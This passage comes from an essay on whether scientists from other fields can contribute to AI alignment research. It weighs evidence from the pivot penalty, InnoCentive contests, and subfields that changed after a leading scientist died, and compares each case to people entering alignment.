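Citations also depend on what insiders think of the work. Cattani and colleagues argue that the distance from a field that helps outsiders have new ideas also makes it hard to get those ideas accepted, because outsiders lack allies and credentials there. Their example is John Harrison, a self-taught craftsman who spent about fifty years on a clock for finding longitude at sea. The committee that judged his work included astronomers, who mostly expected the answer to come from astronomy. Jeppesen and Lakhani use Harrison as an example of what an open contest can achieve, but his case also shows how long an outsider with a good idea may wait for recognition. InnoCentive's judges didn't know who the entrants were, whereas people who cite a paper usually know who wrote it. Part of the pivot penalty may therefore come from how scientists receive newcomers' work rather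 than from its quality.

Public Health Post reports that the most surprising successes come from scientists who travel from one discipline to another. This and the pivot penalty can both be true. Suppose scientists who have moved a long way write 100 papers, of which 2 become influential, both surprising. Everyone else writes 900 papers, of which 90 become influential, but only 1 of those is surprising. Two-thirds of the surprising successes then come from scientists who moved, although each of their papers was only a fifth as likely as anyone else's to become influential.

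For this reason, outsiders might be overrepresented on a list of a field's most original ideas even if they contribute less on average. Someone who values originality above all could still prefer outsiders, since in this example their papers were 18 times as likely to be a surprising success.

A study that counts ideas instead of people still needs a denominator. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Manfred Laubichler and colleagues analysed more than 6,000 documents in evolutionary medicine and found that most innovations arose at the fringe of the field. That would be unsurprising if 80% of the documents were at the fringe. They also define the fringe by a document's ideas, so a fringe document may have an author with a conventional background.

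### When a leading scientist dies

In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened to a scientific subfield after one of its stars died. The star's collaborators published less, while other scientists published more and their work became more likely to be highly cited, according to Works in Progress. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) attributes this to the star's death lowering barriers that had held back relevant ideas from outside.

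This study comes closer to a funder's question than the others do, because it shows what happened when more outsiders came in. It suggests that some able people had stayed away for reasons other than a lack of good ideas. But "outsider" here means someone who had not worked with the star, and many outsiders may have had much the same training as the star's collaborators. *The Social Abduction of Science* points out that apparent outsiders are either new to science or insiders from a distant field. A rise in outsiders' papers could come from either group.

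The rise also doesn't measure how much each outsider contributed. If outsiders wrote 20% more papers, there might have been 20% more outsiders, or the same people might have written more. Comparing outsiders with the collaborators would be unfair, since the collaborators had just lost an important colleague and perhaps that colleague's grants and equipment.

### Which case is most like entering alignment?

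The three better-documented cases differ from each other, and from alignment, in ways that affect an outsider's chances:

| | Contest entrant | Scientist changing topic | Newcomer after a star's death | Person entering alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem | A company | Usually the scientist | Usually the scientist | A mentor, a funder or the newcomer |
| How people recognise success | Criteria set in advance | Citations | Citations | Other researchers' judgement, and sometimes an experiment |
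| Typical effort measured | 43 hours on one solution | One paper | Papers over several years | Months or years |
| State of the field | Insiders had usually tried and failed | Usually established | Established | Young, but with standard methods in some areas |

InnoCentive's contests most resemble the open questions that UK AISI sorts by discipline. A complexity theorist can read such a question, see that a known technique applies and submit a proposal, which is also how Irving hopes outsiders will help. But Jeppesen and Lakhani explain that contests work best when the organiser can say in advance what would count as a solution. Even then, companies considered fewer than a third of their problems solved. For much of alignment, nobody has agreed on what would count as a solution. It is hard, for example, to describe the problem of overseeing a system that people can't understand in a two-page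 document with criteria for awarding a prize.

Changing topic is the closest match for an experienced scientist who takes up alignment today. The first PIBBSS fellows had three months to learn an unfamiliar field and produce something in it. Judging by the pivot penalty, most of their first papers would probably have little impact. The penalty is a weaker guide to how they would do after five years, because by then a physicist's next alignment paper would be close to their recent work and would no longer count as a large pivot. A contribution rate per person-year covers both the slow start and the years after it, so outsiders could have a poor first year and still match their colleagues over a career.

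Machine-learning researchers also change topic when they enter alignment, and how far they move depends on the subfield. Studying how training makes models misbehave is a small change for someone who has trained language models for years, but a philosopher would have to learn a great deal first. The philosopher may be closer to the question of whose wishes an AI system should follow. The pivot penalty is therefore stronger evidence for matching people to problems near their earlier work than for preferring one discipline throughout the field.

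Alignment in its early years was more like radio and X-ray astronomy in the 1960s. Both needed observing methods that most American astronomers had never used, so few insiders had relevant experience, and recent graduates could catch up quickly. Bostrom and other early writers had the same advantage, which a philosopher joining now would lack. The age pattern may still apply, however, since many fellows are students or recent graduates.

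The evidence from the deaths of leading scientists is the least applicable to alignment, because no single researcher dominates alignment the way a star can dominate a small subfield. It would be more relevant if a large fellowship dropped an entry requirement that had kept out, say, biologists. Researchers could then compare work before and after the change in the areas the biologists joined, as Azoulay and colleagues did for subfields that lost a star, though the biologists would come from a more distant field than most of the newcomers in that study.

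A physicist or biologist joining alignment now will probably do worse at first than a machine-learning researcher on problems that call for the usual experiments. The InnoCentive results weakly suggest that the newcomer's best chance of doing better is on a clearly stated problem that machine-learning researchers have failed to solve and for which physics or biology has an untried method.
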